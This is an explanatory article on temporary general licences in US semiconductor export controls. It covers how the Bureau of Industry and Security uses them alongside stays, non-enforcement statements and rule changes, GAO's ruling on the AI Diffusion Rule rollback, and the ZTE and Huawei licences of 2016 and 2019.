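# Temporary general licences in US chip export controls

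## What is a temporary general licence, and what does it leave in place?

A temporary general licence (TGL) is a published, time-limited permission to make exports that would otherwise need an individual licence from the US government. It comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and administers US controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Any company whose shipment fits the terms may rely on a TGL without applying. Once the TGL expires, such shipments need an individual licence again.

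The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued temporary general licences (TGLs) for dealings with ZTE and Huawei, two Chinese telecommunications equipment makers, before it used them in its chip controls. In the chip controls, TGLs have kept existing supply chains running while new restrictions took effect. Understanding a TGL requires knowing the restriction it lifts, so this section starts with the restriction.

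### How a licence requirement arises

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Under *Part 736* of the EAR, a company may go ahead with a transaction unless the regulations expressly require a licence for it. Transactions include exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, where the user or purpose of the goods changes within a foreign country. The EAR also cover some foreign-made goods, either because they contain enough controlled US content or because they were made with US technology.

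Whether a licence requirement applies depends on a handful of facts, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 732* puts as plain questions: what is the item, where is it going, who will receive it, and what will they do with it? (A fifth question covers conduct such as financing a weapons project.)

An item is usually identified by an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a code on the Commerce Control List. ECCN 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and 4A090 covers the computers that contain them. Exporters classify their own items and are responsible for the result, so a wrong classification does not excuse a missing licence.

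The export rules address the question "Where is it going?" through Country Groups, lists that sort countries by how the rules treat them. Groups A:5 and A:6 hold mostly allies and partners. Group D:5 holds countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can move a country between groups, which changes how every rule that refers to those groups applies to that country. In a July final rule, BIS (2026) moved the United Arab Emirates from groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, which opened more licence exceptions for shipments there.

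Whether an export needs a licence can depend on the recipient as well as the destination. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign parties that it has reasonable cause to believe are involved, or may become involved, in activities against US national security or foreign policy interests. When a listed party takes part in a transaction, extra licence requirements apply and most licence exceptions are unavailable, as the Bureau of Industry and Security explains in a rule adding names to the list. In guidance of 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) also told exporters to keep seeking licences for advanced computing items meant for any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in a friendly country is therefore not treated as a local firm. An item that could otherwise be exported without a licence may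 also need one if the exporter knows it will serve a military or weapons purpose.

A single shipment can need a licence both because of the chip's ECCN and destination and because the buyer is on the Entity List. An exporter who has permission under one requirement must still meet the other.

### The forms permission can take

The ordinary export licence is an individual one. A named applicant describes a transaction, and BIS and other agencies review it under a published licence review policy, which may be a presumption of approval, case-by-case review, a presumption of denial or a flat policy of denial. Two products with the same licence requirement can therefore have very different chances of approval.

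A licence exception is a standing authorisation in part 740 of the EAR, usually with no end date. An exporter that meets its conditions can ship without applying for a licence. Most exceptions lift only the prohibitions based on the item and its destination, and they seldom authorise exports to a prohibited end user.

Validated end-user (VEU) status applies to a particular foreign facility. US agencies vet the site in advance, and its suppliers may then send it eligible items without individual licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed the Chinese chip operations of Intel, Samsung and SK hynix from the programme. The agency expected this to result in about 1,000 more licence applications a year. It estimated the added burden at 495 hours, which covers filling in the forms but not waiting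 for a decision.

A temporary general licence (TGL) is a general licence with an expiry date in its text. Like a licence exception, a general licence is open to anyone who meets its terms, but BIS has placed its chip-related general licences among the General Orders, a set of numbered orders in a supplement to part 736. One of them, General Order No. 6, from September 2024, has no end date. It lets companies keep sharing technology for gate-all-around transistors, the structure used in the newest chips, with users in A:5 and A:6 countries who had already begun working with it, and it requires annual reports to BIS.

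### The parts of a temporary general licence

In February 2025, General Order No. 4, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 736—General Orders*, contained two temporary general licences, one for parts of chipmaking equipment and one for advanced computing items. The second shows more clearly how such a licence is structured.

The temporary general licence "only overcomes" the licence requirements in one paragraph of the Export Administration Regulations, § 742.6(a)(6)(iii), which covers AI chips and related items. Every other requirement in the regulations still applies.

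The licence then lists the items it covers by ECCN. It does not cover an unlisted item, however similar that item is to a listed one.

The TGL's main limits were on which companies could be involved and where. For AI chips, the company receiving the goods could operate in China, but neither it nor its ultimate parent could be headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. It could do certain kinds of work on the goods, such as assembly, testing and distribution. The eventual user had to be outside the restricted country groups and could not be a D:5 or Macau company. The TGL thus let goods pass through a restricted country on the way to an unrestricted user. A separate clause barred companies from using it to develop or produce the listed items at the direction of a firm headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.

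Two other limits in the EAR still applied. Transactions involving a party on the Entity List or the separate Military End-User List remained subject to those lists' licence requirements. A shipment also still required a licence if the exporter knew of some other prohibited end use or end user.

This follows from that order's wording, and other TGLs overcome different requirements. General Order No. 7, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) published together with a rule extending list-based controls to companies owned by listed parties, overcomes the Entity List and Military End-User List requirements for certain unlisted affiliates only, and leaves the chip controls in § 742.6 in place. To know whether it may ship, a company therefore has to check which requirements a TGL names, not just that one is in force.

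Companies using General Order No. 4 also had to keep the directives, or instructions, they sent to suppliers and a list of the recipients. Unlike General Order No. 6, General Order No. 4 did not require companies to report to BIS. Exporters judged their own eligibility, and BIS would see their reasoning only if it asked for it.

The end date comes last, and it can differ between items in the same order. The permission for AI chips ran to 31 December 2025, while those for high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip) and for equipment parts ran to 31 December 2026. By 28 November 2026, a month before those later dates, the current regulations had only the word "Reserved" in the order's place. General Order No. 7 was still printed in the regulations, but its end date had passed and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had suspended it along with the ownership rule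 it accompanied. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended that suspension, known as a stay, until 10 January 2027.

### One shipment on three dates

Calder Devices, an invented company in Oregon, designs an AI chip that falls under ECCN 3A090.b, the lower of the two performance tiers for such chips. Calder wants to send 5,000 of the chips to a German company's plant in Suzhou, China, which will mount them on boards and test them. The finished boards will go to a data centre operator in Munich. Nobody in the chain is on a restricted-party list, the end use is civilian, and no licence exception applies.

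In the June 2026 version, one sentence of *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, in the eCFR (the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations), requires a licence to send 3A090.b chips to or within a country in group D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless that country is also in A:5 or A:6. China is in D:5. BIS revised neighbouring provisions several times between 2022 and 2026, so the example keeps this sentence and the review policy behind it fixed, and changes only the TGL, using the terms of General Order No. 4.

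The day before the TGL takes effect, Calder checks the item and the destination and finds that the sentence applies, so it needs an individual licence. Applications to send such chips to China face a presumption of denial, so Calder will probably look for a test plant in another country, or wait.

While the TGL is valid, the licence requirement in § 742.6 is unchanged and still applies to this shipment. But the TGL names that paragraph, and the shipment meets its conditions: the chip is on the TGL's list, the plant's parent is German, mounting and testing are permitted work, and the final user is in Munich. Calder therefore ships the chips without applying for a licence and keeps its records.

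The TGL would not cover the shipment, however, if the boards were going to a buyer in Shanghai. If the plant itself were on the Entity List, Calder would need a licence for that separate reason, even though the chip, the work and the Munich customer all fitted the TGL's terms.

On 1 January 2026, the day after the temporary general licence ends, Calder has a second batch of 5,000 chips, identical to the first, for the same plant and customer. The sentence in § 742.6 has the same wording as on the two earlier dates. Calder again needs an individual licence and again faces a presumption of denial, without BIS having to reimpose anything.

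If chips from the first batch are still in Suzhou, the finished boards can leave for Munich on this wording, because the sentence restricts shipments to or within the listed country groups and Germany is in A:5. Calder could no longer rely on the TGL to move untested chips to a different company's plant in Shanghai, because that would be a transfer within China. General Order No. 4 also had no savings clause, the provision that lets goods already on their way finish the journey under the old terms. A batch still in the air at midnight on 31 December would therefore have been a legal problem for Calder.

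### What it means to recalibrate a control

Recalibrating a control means changing how much trade it stops. Calder's case shows that this can happen without any change to the control's wording. How much trade a control stops depends on its text, the exceptions and licences around it, and how officials review the remaining applications.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sometimes changes the text of its rules. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, created a new licence requirement for chips bound for data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. It also added requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The law firm Morrison Foerster pointed out in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that BIS nevertheless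 kept a licence exception for advanced chip manufacturing and added a conditional 30-day savings clause for shipments already en route.

Review policy can matter just as much. In January a BIS rule in the Federal Register (2026), the government's daily journal, kept the licence requirement for exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker AI chips, but replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review of applications. Conditions included independent testing in the United States and a cap on volumes to China at half of US sales. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default. If Calder had exported its second batch from the United States a few weeks later, it might have had a real chance of a licence.

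A control can also remain in the regulations while restricting very little. In June 2026 the eCFR still showed a worldwide licence requirement for the most powerful AI chips, which the AI Diffusion Rule had introduced in January 2025. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally withdraw it until November 2026. For roughly a year and a half, the printed requirement made US policy look much stricter than it was, although older requirements for Chinese-headquartered buyers stayed in force throughout.

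A TGL permits the shipments it describes for as long as it runs, but leaves the underlying licence requirement in place. How much it loosens the control depends on how many shipments fit the description and where the goods end up. Because the requirement remains, BIS can restore it in full by letting the TGL expire, but has to publish something new to continue the relief.

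## How does it differ in law from changing a rule?

A temporary general licence (TGL) does not change the wording of a control, but BIS has to amend the EAR to create one. The TGLs for ZTE, Huawei and the chip supply chain all appeared in the Federal Register as amendments. In form, then, a TGL is itself a rule change. It differs from an ordinary amendment mainly in that it expires unless BIS extends it.

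### A rule that works around another rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put ZTE on the Entity List on 8 March 2016 and eased the restrictions 16 days later in its *Temporary General License* (2016). BIS labelled the document a final rule and wrote that it "does not amend the Entity List, but modifies an entry". Three years later, BIS used almost the same sentence for Huawei and 68 of its affiliates in its *Temporary General License* (2019). The Department of Commerce (2019) told the press that this licence was "amending" the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

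Both rules added a supplement to part 744, which contains the Entity List, and each supplement opens with the word "notwithstanding". Despite Huawei's entry on the list, the 2019 supplement restored, from 20 May through 19 August, some of the requirements that had applied on 15 May, the day before the listing. The entry stayed on the list, and its licence requirement still governed every transaction outside the TGL. The chip TGLs work in the same way but are in part 736. BIS amended that part and eleven others in its October 2023 chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*.

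Instead of issuing a TGL, BIS could have eased the Huawei restrictions by rewriting the list entry, for example to exclude the maintenance of existing networks. Exporters would at first have had much the same freedom, but a rewritten entry stays in force until BIS publishes another rule. A TGL expires on a fixed date, and the restriction then returns unless BIS extends the licence. BIS extended the Huawei licence from 19 August to 18 November by publishing a further final rule in the Federal Register.

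A temporary general licence is not much easier to cancel early than an ordinary amendment. The ZTE rule relaxed the requirements until 30 June 2016 "unless amended", so BIS could have ended the period early only by publishing another rule. The US government could decide "in its sole discretion" whether to renew the licence, so ZTE had no right to more time.

While a temporary general licence (TGL) is in force, it has the same legal force as the control it makes an exception to. A shipment that meets its terms is authorised and remains lawful after the TGL expires. An exporter whose shipment does not meet the terms has shipped without a required licence.

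### What BIS can skip

BIS can rewrite a control as quickly as it can issue a TGL, because the law exempts both kinds of rule from the usual procedure.

Temporary general licences and rule changes both draw their authority from ECRA. Section 1753 provides for the regulation of exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Section 1754 lists particular powers, such as keeping a list of restricted foreign parties, and ends with a power to take any other action necessary to carry out the Act, unless the law otherwise prohibits it. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited both sections in November 2026 when it extended the stay of its affiliates rule.

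When most federal agencies change a rule, the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) ordinarily requires them to publish a proposal, take public comments and allow some time before the final rule takes effect. These duties are in section 553 of title 5, which does not apply to government actions under ECRA. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), 50 U.S.C. § 4821(a), exempts those actions from section 553, sections 701 to 706 and other parts of title 5, with two exceptions for penalty proceedings. The Huawei TGL, for example, took effect on 20 May 2019, two days before the Federal Register printed it.

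BIS also issued the ZTE licence without waiting for public comment, but it did so before ECRA and on a different legal basis. The older export statute had expired in 2001, and successive presidents had kept the regulations in force under an emergency powers law. BIS relied on the APA's own exception for military and foreign affairs functions, and added that waiting for comments would harm national security.

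BIS can still invite comments, and it usually does so for its large packages of chip controls. It issues an interim final rule, which takes effect first and is open to comment afterwards, as it did with the October 2023 chip rule. The ZTE and Huawei TGLs were final rules with no invitation to comment. The older export statute included a statement of congressional intent in favour of public participation, which still appears in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, but it concerned regulations "imposing controls". That statement would have had little bearing on a TGL, which relaxes controls.

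#### Courts

ECRA also exempts actions taken under it from sections 701 to 706 of the APA, which let a court set aside an agency's action as arbitrary or procedurally defective. A critic who thinks a TGL is reckless therefore cannot bring the ordinary challenge, and neither can a company that wanted a longer licence. The exemption predates ECRA. The National Academies noted that the Export Administration Act of 1979 was the only major export control statute that exempted the Commerce Department from APA review.

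The exemption does not bar every court challenge. Constitutional claims do not depend on those sections, and neither do claims that BIS acted wholly outside its statute. BIS evidently expects some litigation. In 2020 it issued a procedure for giving classified information privately to a court "reviewing any agency action under the EAR", as quoted in Visual Compliance's *Information Sharing for Purposes of Judicial Review* (2020).

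#### Congress

ECRA leaves two duties towards Congress in place. Under § 4821, the president must notify committees of the Senate and the House in advance of proposed amendments to the EAR. PolicyRisk's *Administrative Procedure* includes this duty in its summary of the section. The second duty comes from the Congressional Review Act (CRA) of 1996, which still applies because it begins at section 801 of title 5, and ECRA's list of provisions that do not apply ends at section 706.

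Under the Congressional Review Act (CRA), before a new rule can take effect, the agency must send it to both houses of Congress and to the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. For 60 days, Congress can then use special procedures to pass a resolution of disapproval. If the resolution becomes law, the rule has no force, and the agency may not reissue it in substantially the same form.

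The Act excludes rules of "particular applicability", which are addressed to an identified party and based on that party's circumstances. A chip TGL that any qualifying exporter can use does not fit that description. The ZTE licence is harder to classify, because it named two recipients but let any exporter deal with them.

The CRA is a weak check on a short licence. The Huawei TGL ran for 90 days. To overturn it in that time, Congress would have had to pass a resolution and either get it signed by the president whose administration had issued the licence or override a veto. The Act also delays major rules by 60 days, but agencies often miss this requirement. GAO's *Congressional Review Act* (2026) found that 119 of the 462 major rules issued between January 2021 and January 2025 had effective dates inconsistent with the waiting period.

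### Which agencies must agree

The End-User Review Committee, not the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) alone, decides who is on the Entity List. Commerce chairs the committee, and the other members are the departments of State, Defense and Energy, and the Treasury where appropriate. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the committee adds a party by majority vote, but it needs a unanimous vote to remove or modify an entry. It has 30 days to vote on a proposal, unless all its members agree to postpone the vote.

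The validated end-user programme also favours restriction. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* requires a unanimous vote to approve a facility but only a majority vote to remove it.

Under the unanimity rule, a single objecting department can slow relief but cannot be sure of blocking it. An agency that dislikes the outcome can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board, and finally to the president. The Advisory Committee and the Review Board can both decide without unanimity.

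A TGL for a listed company probably needs the same unanimous committee vote as taking the company off the list, though the published documents leave some doubt. BIS stated the unanimity rule in both the ZTE and the Huawei notices. It described the ZTE licence as modifying an entry, in response to ZTE's formal request for removal or modification. For Huawei, it wrote that it was acting "pursuant to Supplement No. 5", which deals only with the committee's procedures.

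In both notices, however, BIS states that the rule "does not amend the Entity List". Under Supplement No. 5, a committee proposal to change any part of the EAR other than the Entity List or the Military End-User List is only a recommendation that must still go through the regular interagency review. If a TGL is a change of that kind, the unanimity rule does not apply to it. Neither notice records a vote. But BIS would have had little reason to refer to Supplement No. 5 if it had thought the committee's procedures irrelevant, so the better reading is that a TGL requires a unanimous vote. On that reading, the voting rules make a TGL no easier to obtain than a removal from the Entity List, but it may be easier in practice because a department can agree to three months of relief without agreeing that the listing was wrong.

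The chip TGLs do not raise this question. They relax requirements based on the item and its destination and do not change list entries, so they go through the same interagency review as any other amendment.

Executive Order 12866 provides for a further step, White House review, when a rule is "significant". BIS classed both the ZTE and the Huawei licences as not significant.

### Relief by press release: the AI Diffusion Rule

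The AI Diffusion Rule shows what happens when the government eases a control without changing the regulations. BIS published the rule on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It imposed a worldwide licence requirement for chips and a new control on model weights, the numerical parameters inside a trained AI model. It also added licence exceptions and revised the validated end-user scheme for data centres. The rule was already in effect when BIS published it, but companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it and until January 2026 to comply with certain provisions.

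On 13 May, two days before the main deadline, the Commerce Department issued a press release. According to the summary in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, BIS would publish a notice rescinding the rule, tell its enforcement officials not to enforce it in the meantime, and issue a replacement "in the future". The department described the rescission as "announced" on its web page but "initiated" in the PDF version, which was dated a day earlier. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) recorded an updated press release three days later.

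None of this altered the EAR. On 26 February 2026, BIS sent the White House a final rule for review, which was listed on the agenda as rescinding portions of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS withdrew the draft about two weeks later, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported. Most of the AI Diffusion Rule was formally rescinded only in November 2026.

#### GAO's decision

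In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the announcement was a rule under the CRA. GAO replied on 12 May 2026 in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act*, which divided the press release into two parts.

It was too early to review the planned rescission. Commerce had said it was only starting a process, and GAO agreed because the department had taken none of the steps needed to repeal the rule.

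The Government Accountability Office (GAO) took a different view of the instruction not to enforce. It applied the Administrative Procedure Act's definition of a rule, which the Congressional Review Act borrows: an agency statement of general or particular applicability and future effect that implements law or policy. GAO found that the press release met this definition because it came from an agency, covered every regulated company, and announced how Commerce would act from then on.

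The first of Commerce's two objections was that the announcement was not final. GAO replied that the department had not asked for comments or issued a draft, and had not identified any further step after which the instruction might change.

Commerce also argued that it was merely using its discretion over enforcement. It cited earlier GAO decisions that found policies exempt from the CRA, such as a Justice Department memorandum on prosecuting people who crossed the border illegally. GAO answered that the agencies in those cases had left people's underlying legal rights and obligations unchanged. The Diffusion Rule announcement, by contrast, suspended licensing and reporting duties for everyone. GAO cited Commerce's own prediction of a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties" as evidence that the effect was substantial.

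The decision is useful for understanding TGLs because GAO contrasted the announcement with a temporary measure. In 2024 it had considered the Education Department's "On-Ramp", a twelve-month period in which borrowers who missed student loan payments would not be reported to credit bureaus or placed in default. GAO found that measure exempt because payments remained due and interest kept accruing, so only the timing of penalties had changed. Its finding depended on whether the legal obligation survived, and the shortness of the period was not decisive.

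Under that test, a TGL has the same status as the Diffusion Rule announcement, because an exporter whose shipment meets the TGL's conditions does not have to seek an individual licence while it is in force. GAO did not discuss TGLs, but its reasoning supports BIS's practice of publishing them as rules.

GAO held that Commerce had to submit the non-enforcement policy to Congress and the Comptroller General before the policy could take effect. But GAO belongs to the legislative branch and cannot annul an action of the Commerce Department. Its decision set no deadline or penalty, did not order Commerce to start enforcing the Diffusion Rule, and did not decide whether exporters who had relied on the press release had broken the law. The law firm Pillsbury reported that GAO had confirmed that BIS had not submitted the press release, and that BIS had not indicated whether it would.

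The decision did give Congress an opening to pass a disapproval resolution. Senator Warren had the text printed in the Congressional Record that month, which the Senate by custom treats as starting the period for such a resolution. In an earlier case, after GAO found in 2008 that a federal letter on children's health insurance was a rule, a disapproval resolution followed in the Senate but not in the House, according to *GAO CRA Opinions and Related Action on Joint Resolutions of Disapproval* (2025), from Senator Schiff's office. A resolution against the May 2025 announcement would, oddly, have struck down the relief and left the Diffusion Rule in place.

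In practice, companies faced legal risk. Pillsbury pointed out that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect and that ECRA's limitation period is five years. It added that General Prohibition 10, which bars dealing in goods known to have been exported unlawfully, could make others besides the exporter liable.

When Calder Devices, the invented chip designer, shipped its first batch to Suzhou under a TGL, a provision of the EAR authorised the shipment. If BIS had only announced in a press release that it would not enforce the requirement, the EAR would still have prohibited the shipment, though a court might well have given weight to Calder's reliance on the announcement.

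#### The guidance of 31 May 2026

The press release also did not make clear how much of the regulations BIS had stopped enforcing. The licence requirement for foreign subsidiaries of companies from D:5 countries or Macau dated from November 2023 and was originally in § 744.23. The Diffusion Rule moved the part covering the most powerful chips into § 742.6 and made it part of the new worldwide requirement. Once BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters could reasonably ask whether it had also stopped enforcing the older requirement. If it had, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia might be able to buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence.

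Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that an anonymous memo making roughly this argument began to circulate in Washington on 29 May. Citing Bloomberg, it also reports that Trump administration officials disagreed about whether their policy had opened a gap. It puts the length of the gap at nearly 18 months, which is too high if counted from the May 2025 announcement, just over a year before the guidance.

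The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied on 31 May with *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which said that the 2023 requirement had continued throughout. The policy of not enforcing the worldwide requirement did not apply to chips for companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or for their subsidiaries. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) said this resolved an ambiguity that the rollback had created.

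It closed the ambiguity, but § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A) was now enforceable against some buyers and not others, and a reader could not tell from its text which buyers were exempt. With a TGL, the regulations themselves would have identified the exempt transactions.

The guidance also included a reprieve for "bona fide" data-centre operators. If their activities were otherwise consistent with the EAR, they did not have to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing advanced computing items "because of this guidance, until further notice from BIS". Like a TGL, the reprieve kept existing operations running while the government clarified a restriction, but its legal effect was much weaker. BIS did not define "bona fide", set an end date or authorise new shipments. Nor did it declare the ongoing use lawful. It said only that the guidance was no reason to stop, and in the next paragraph it directed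 companies to the rules on reporting their own violations.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had a more formal way to suspend a rule. When it put its affiliates rule on hold in November 2025, it published the suspension in the Federal Register as a "final rule; stay", with an end date of 9 November 2026.

### The instruments compared

The table compares a TGL with six other ways BIS can change how a control works. "Letter" here means a communication to one company that BIS does not publish as a rule. Supplement No. 5 provides for one kind, the "is informed" letter, which officials send when the End-User Review Committee prefers to notify a party individually instead of amending the EAR. Such letters usually impose a requirement, but BIS can also grant permission by letter.

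| Instrument | Where published | Who may rely on it | Does it end by itself? | How it is withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary general licence | Federal Register, then the EAR | Anyone whose transaction meets the terms | Yes, on the printed date | It lapses, or BIS publishes a rule ending it early |
| Amendment of the control | Federal Register, then the EAR | Everyone the control covers | Normally no | Another amendment |
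| Change of licence review policy | Federal Register, then the EAR | Applicants, who still need an individual licence | Normally no | Another amendment |
| Stay | Federal Register | Everyone subject to the suspended rule | Yes, if it has an end date | It lapses, or BIS publishes a rule ending it early |
| Non-enforcement statement | Press release or BIS website | Nobody gains legal permission; companies within its scope expect BIS not to act | Only if it has an end date | A new statement, or a rule that replaces the policy |
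| Licence exception | Federal Register, then part 740 of the EAR | Anyone who meets the conditions | Usually no | An amendment of part 740 |
| Letter to one company | Normally unpublished | The company that receives it | Only if the letter sets a date | Another letter, or a rule that overrides it |

A stay suspends all or a stated part of a rule for everyone, while a TGL leaves the rule in force and exempts only the transactions it describes. The table does not show this difference, so the two look alike there.

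## What did the ZTE and Huawei licences allow?

The ZTE licence of 2016 let companies trade with ZTE almost as if BIS had never listed it. The much narrower Huawei licence of 2019 let companies maintain equipment that Huawei had already sold, share security information with Huawei and, for the first three months, work with it on technical standards. The aims differed too. ZTE could keep its relief only by cooperating with the US government, whereas BIS issued the Huawei licence to give Huawei's customers time to find other suppliers.

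### ZTE: relief in return for cooperation

BIS listed ZTE mainly because of two of the company's own documents, according to Iran Watch's *Documents Pertaining to the Addition of ZTE Corporation and Related Entities* (2016). One described a plan to send controlled goods to Iran through "detached" companies, meaning shell companies. The listing of 8 March 2016 covered ZTE Corporation, its affiliate ZTE Kangxun, the Beijing company 8-Star and the Iranian company ZTE Parsian. Steptoe's *BIS Adds Four ZTE Entities to the Entity List* noted that exporters now needed a licence to send these four companies any item subject to the EAR.

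The TGL that followed on 24 March applied only to ZTE Corporation and ZTE Kangxun. For those two companies, BIS restored the rules of 7 March, the day before the listing. Suppliers needed a licence only for sales that had required one then. BIS did not restrict how the goods could be used, so US companies could sell chips to ZTE for new products as well as spare parts for old ones. Because BIS set no limit on quantity, ZTE could also build up stock.

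BIS said in the Federal Register that the two companies had made "binding commitments" to the US government, but it did not publish the commitments. It could renew the licence only if the government found that the companies were carrying them out on time and otherwise cooperating. ZTE (2016) said it expected to fulfil all of its commitments so that BIS would remove it from the list permanently.

BIS renewed the licence four times without changing anything but the end date. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the sequence in its last renewal notice:

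- on 28 June 2016, to 30 August
- on 19 August 2016, to 28 November
- on 18 November 2016, to 27 February 2017
- on 24 February 2017, to 29 March 2017.

By the first renewal, ZTE had replaced three senior executives, including its chief executive, and hired specialists in US export controls, according to news reports cited in Cooley's *US Extends Temporary License for Exports to Chinese Telecom Company ZTE* (2016).

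The case seemed to be resolved in March 2017, when ZTE agreed to plead guilty and pay civil and criminal penalties of up to $1.19 billion, $300 million of it suspended. On 29 March, the licence's last day, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Removal of Certain Persons From the Entity List* (2017) took both companies off the list and deleted the TGL. The same rule added Shi Lirong, the former chief executive who had signed the plan for shell companies, to the list. BIS removed the companies because it found that ZTE had kept its commitments and cooperated.

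A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) learned that ZTE had been lying to it while the licence was in force. According to the BIS *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*, ZTE wrote to the government on 30 November 2016, twelve days after the third renewal, describing how it was disciplining staff involved in the Iran scheme. It did not send the letters of reprimand it had described until about March 2018, after BIS asked for evidence. All but one of the relevant employees named in the November letter or in a second one from July 2017 received their bonuses for 2016.

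ZTE had also falsely told investigators that it stopped shipping to Iran in March 2012. It began to correct that statement only on 6 April 2016, thirteen days after BIS issued the TGL. In the weeks before the listing, a team of ZTE employees had been destroying records of the company's later business with Iran.

The threat of losing the licence may well have pushed ZTE towards a settlement, but it did not make the company truthful. BIS had to judge ZTE's cooperation partly on ZTE's own reports, and it renewed the licence once more and delisted the company before it discovered that the November letter was false. In April 2018 it activated a seven-year ban on exports to ZTE that it had suspended as part of the settlement. (It lifted the ban that July, after a new settlement.)

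### Huawei: four permitted activities

BIS listed Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on 16 May 2019, citing a federal indictment in New York that accused Huawei of violating US law and obstructing investigators. The TGL that followed four days later restored only some of the earlier rules, whereas ZTE's had restored them all.

The Bureau of Industry and Security permitted four activities:

- **Existing networks.** Companies could maintain and support networks and equipment that were already fully operational, including with software updates, under contracts signed by 16 May 2019.
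- **Existing handsets.** They could service Huawei phones of models that were on the market by the same date.
- **Security research.** They could tell Huawei about security flaws in its products when this was part of research needed to keep existing networks and equipment reliable.
- **5G standards.** They could work with Huawei in recognised international bodies that write the technical standards for 5G mobile networks.

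Other licence requirements still applied, so a network component that had needed an individual licence for China before the listing still needed one, even for a routine repair. BIS also ruled out any dealings involving Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan or Syria.

The licence concerned goods, software and technology going to Huawei. BIS later confirmed that the Entity List does not restrict imports, so a US carrier did not need a TGL to buy Huawei equipment. But maintenance can require transfers to Huawei. For example, a carrier might have to return a faulty unit or share technical data, and a US software company might have to supply code for an update. After Huawei was listed, each of those transfers could need a licence.

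Unlike ZTE, Huawei did not have to do anything to earn a renewal. The first notice contained no commitments by the company and no test of its cooperation.

#### The certification

Before shipping, an exporter had to write a statement explaining how the transaction fitted the licence, and then keep it. In August 2019, BIS instead made exporters obtain the statement from the Huawei company that would receive the goods.

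Someone with the authority to bind that Huawei company had to sign the new form, list the items and their quantities, and identify which permitted activities they were for. A general assurance that the shipment came within the TGL was not enough. The signatory also had to promise that the company would show its records to US officials. For network maintenance, the exporter also needed proof of a contract from before the cut-off date. An exporter could reuse one form for repeat shipments of the same item to the same recipient if it kept a log.

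The change made sense because Huawei was better placed than a supplier to know where a part would end up. But it also made the licence depend on statements from a company that US prosecutors had accused of deception, and it came only sixteen months after BIS had punished ZTE for false assurances. BIS would see the statements only if it asked for them.

### Five renewals and one narrowing

BIS first issued the Huawei licence for 90 days, then extended it five times, so it lasted almost fifteen months. Most of the extensions changed only the end date.

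| Published | Permitted trade until | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2019 | 19 August 2019 | First version, in force from 20 May |
| 21 August 2019 | 18 November 2019 | New exclusions; 5G standards work removed; certification by Huawei; 46 affiliates added |
| 20 November 2019 | 16 February 2020 | End date |
| 18 February 2020 | 1 April 2020 | End date |
| 12 March 2020 | 15 May 2020 | End date; BIS asked for public comments in a separate notice |
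| 18 May 2020 | 13 August 2020 | End date |

Akin Gump's *Commerce Offers 15-Day Comment Period on Huawei TGL* suggested that the March 2020 extension could be the last. BIS granted one more in May, explaining that it was still reviewing the comments.

The August 2019 renewal did the most to define the licence's scope. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presented most of its changes as clarifications, but several ruled out broad readings of the licence. An "existing network" now had to belong to a third party, such as a telephone company, and be serving that party's customers, so Huawei's own network did not count. Support could not extend to general-purpose computers or equipment for ordinary business use, and BIS gave semiconductor production equipment as an example of what the licence excluded. Software updates could fix bugs and security holes but could not add to a product's capabilities.

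One change widened the licence. BIS replaced "handsets" with a category that also included tablets, smart watches and mobile hotspots, and added home equipment such as internet gateways and set-top boxes. The models still had to have been on the market by 16 May 2019.

BIS added another 46 Huawei affiliates to the Entity List on the same day and extended the TGL to them.

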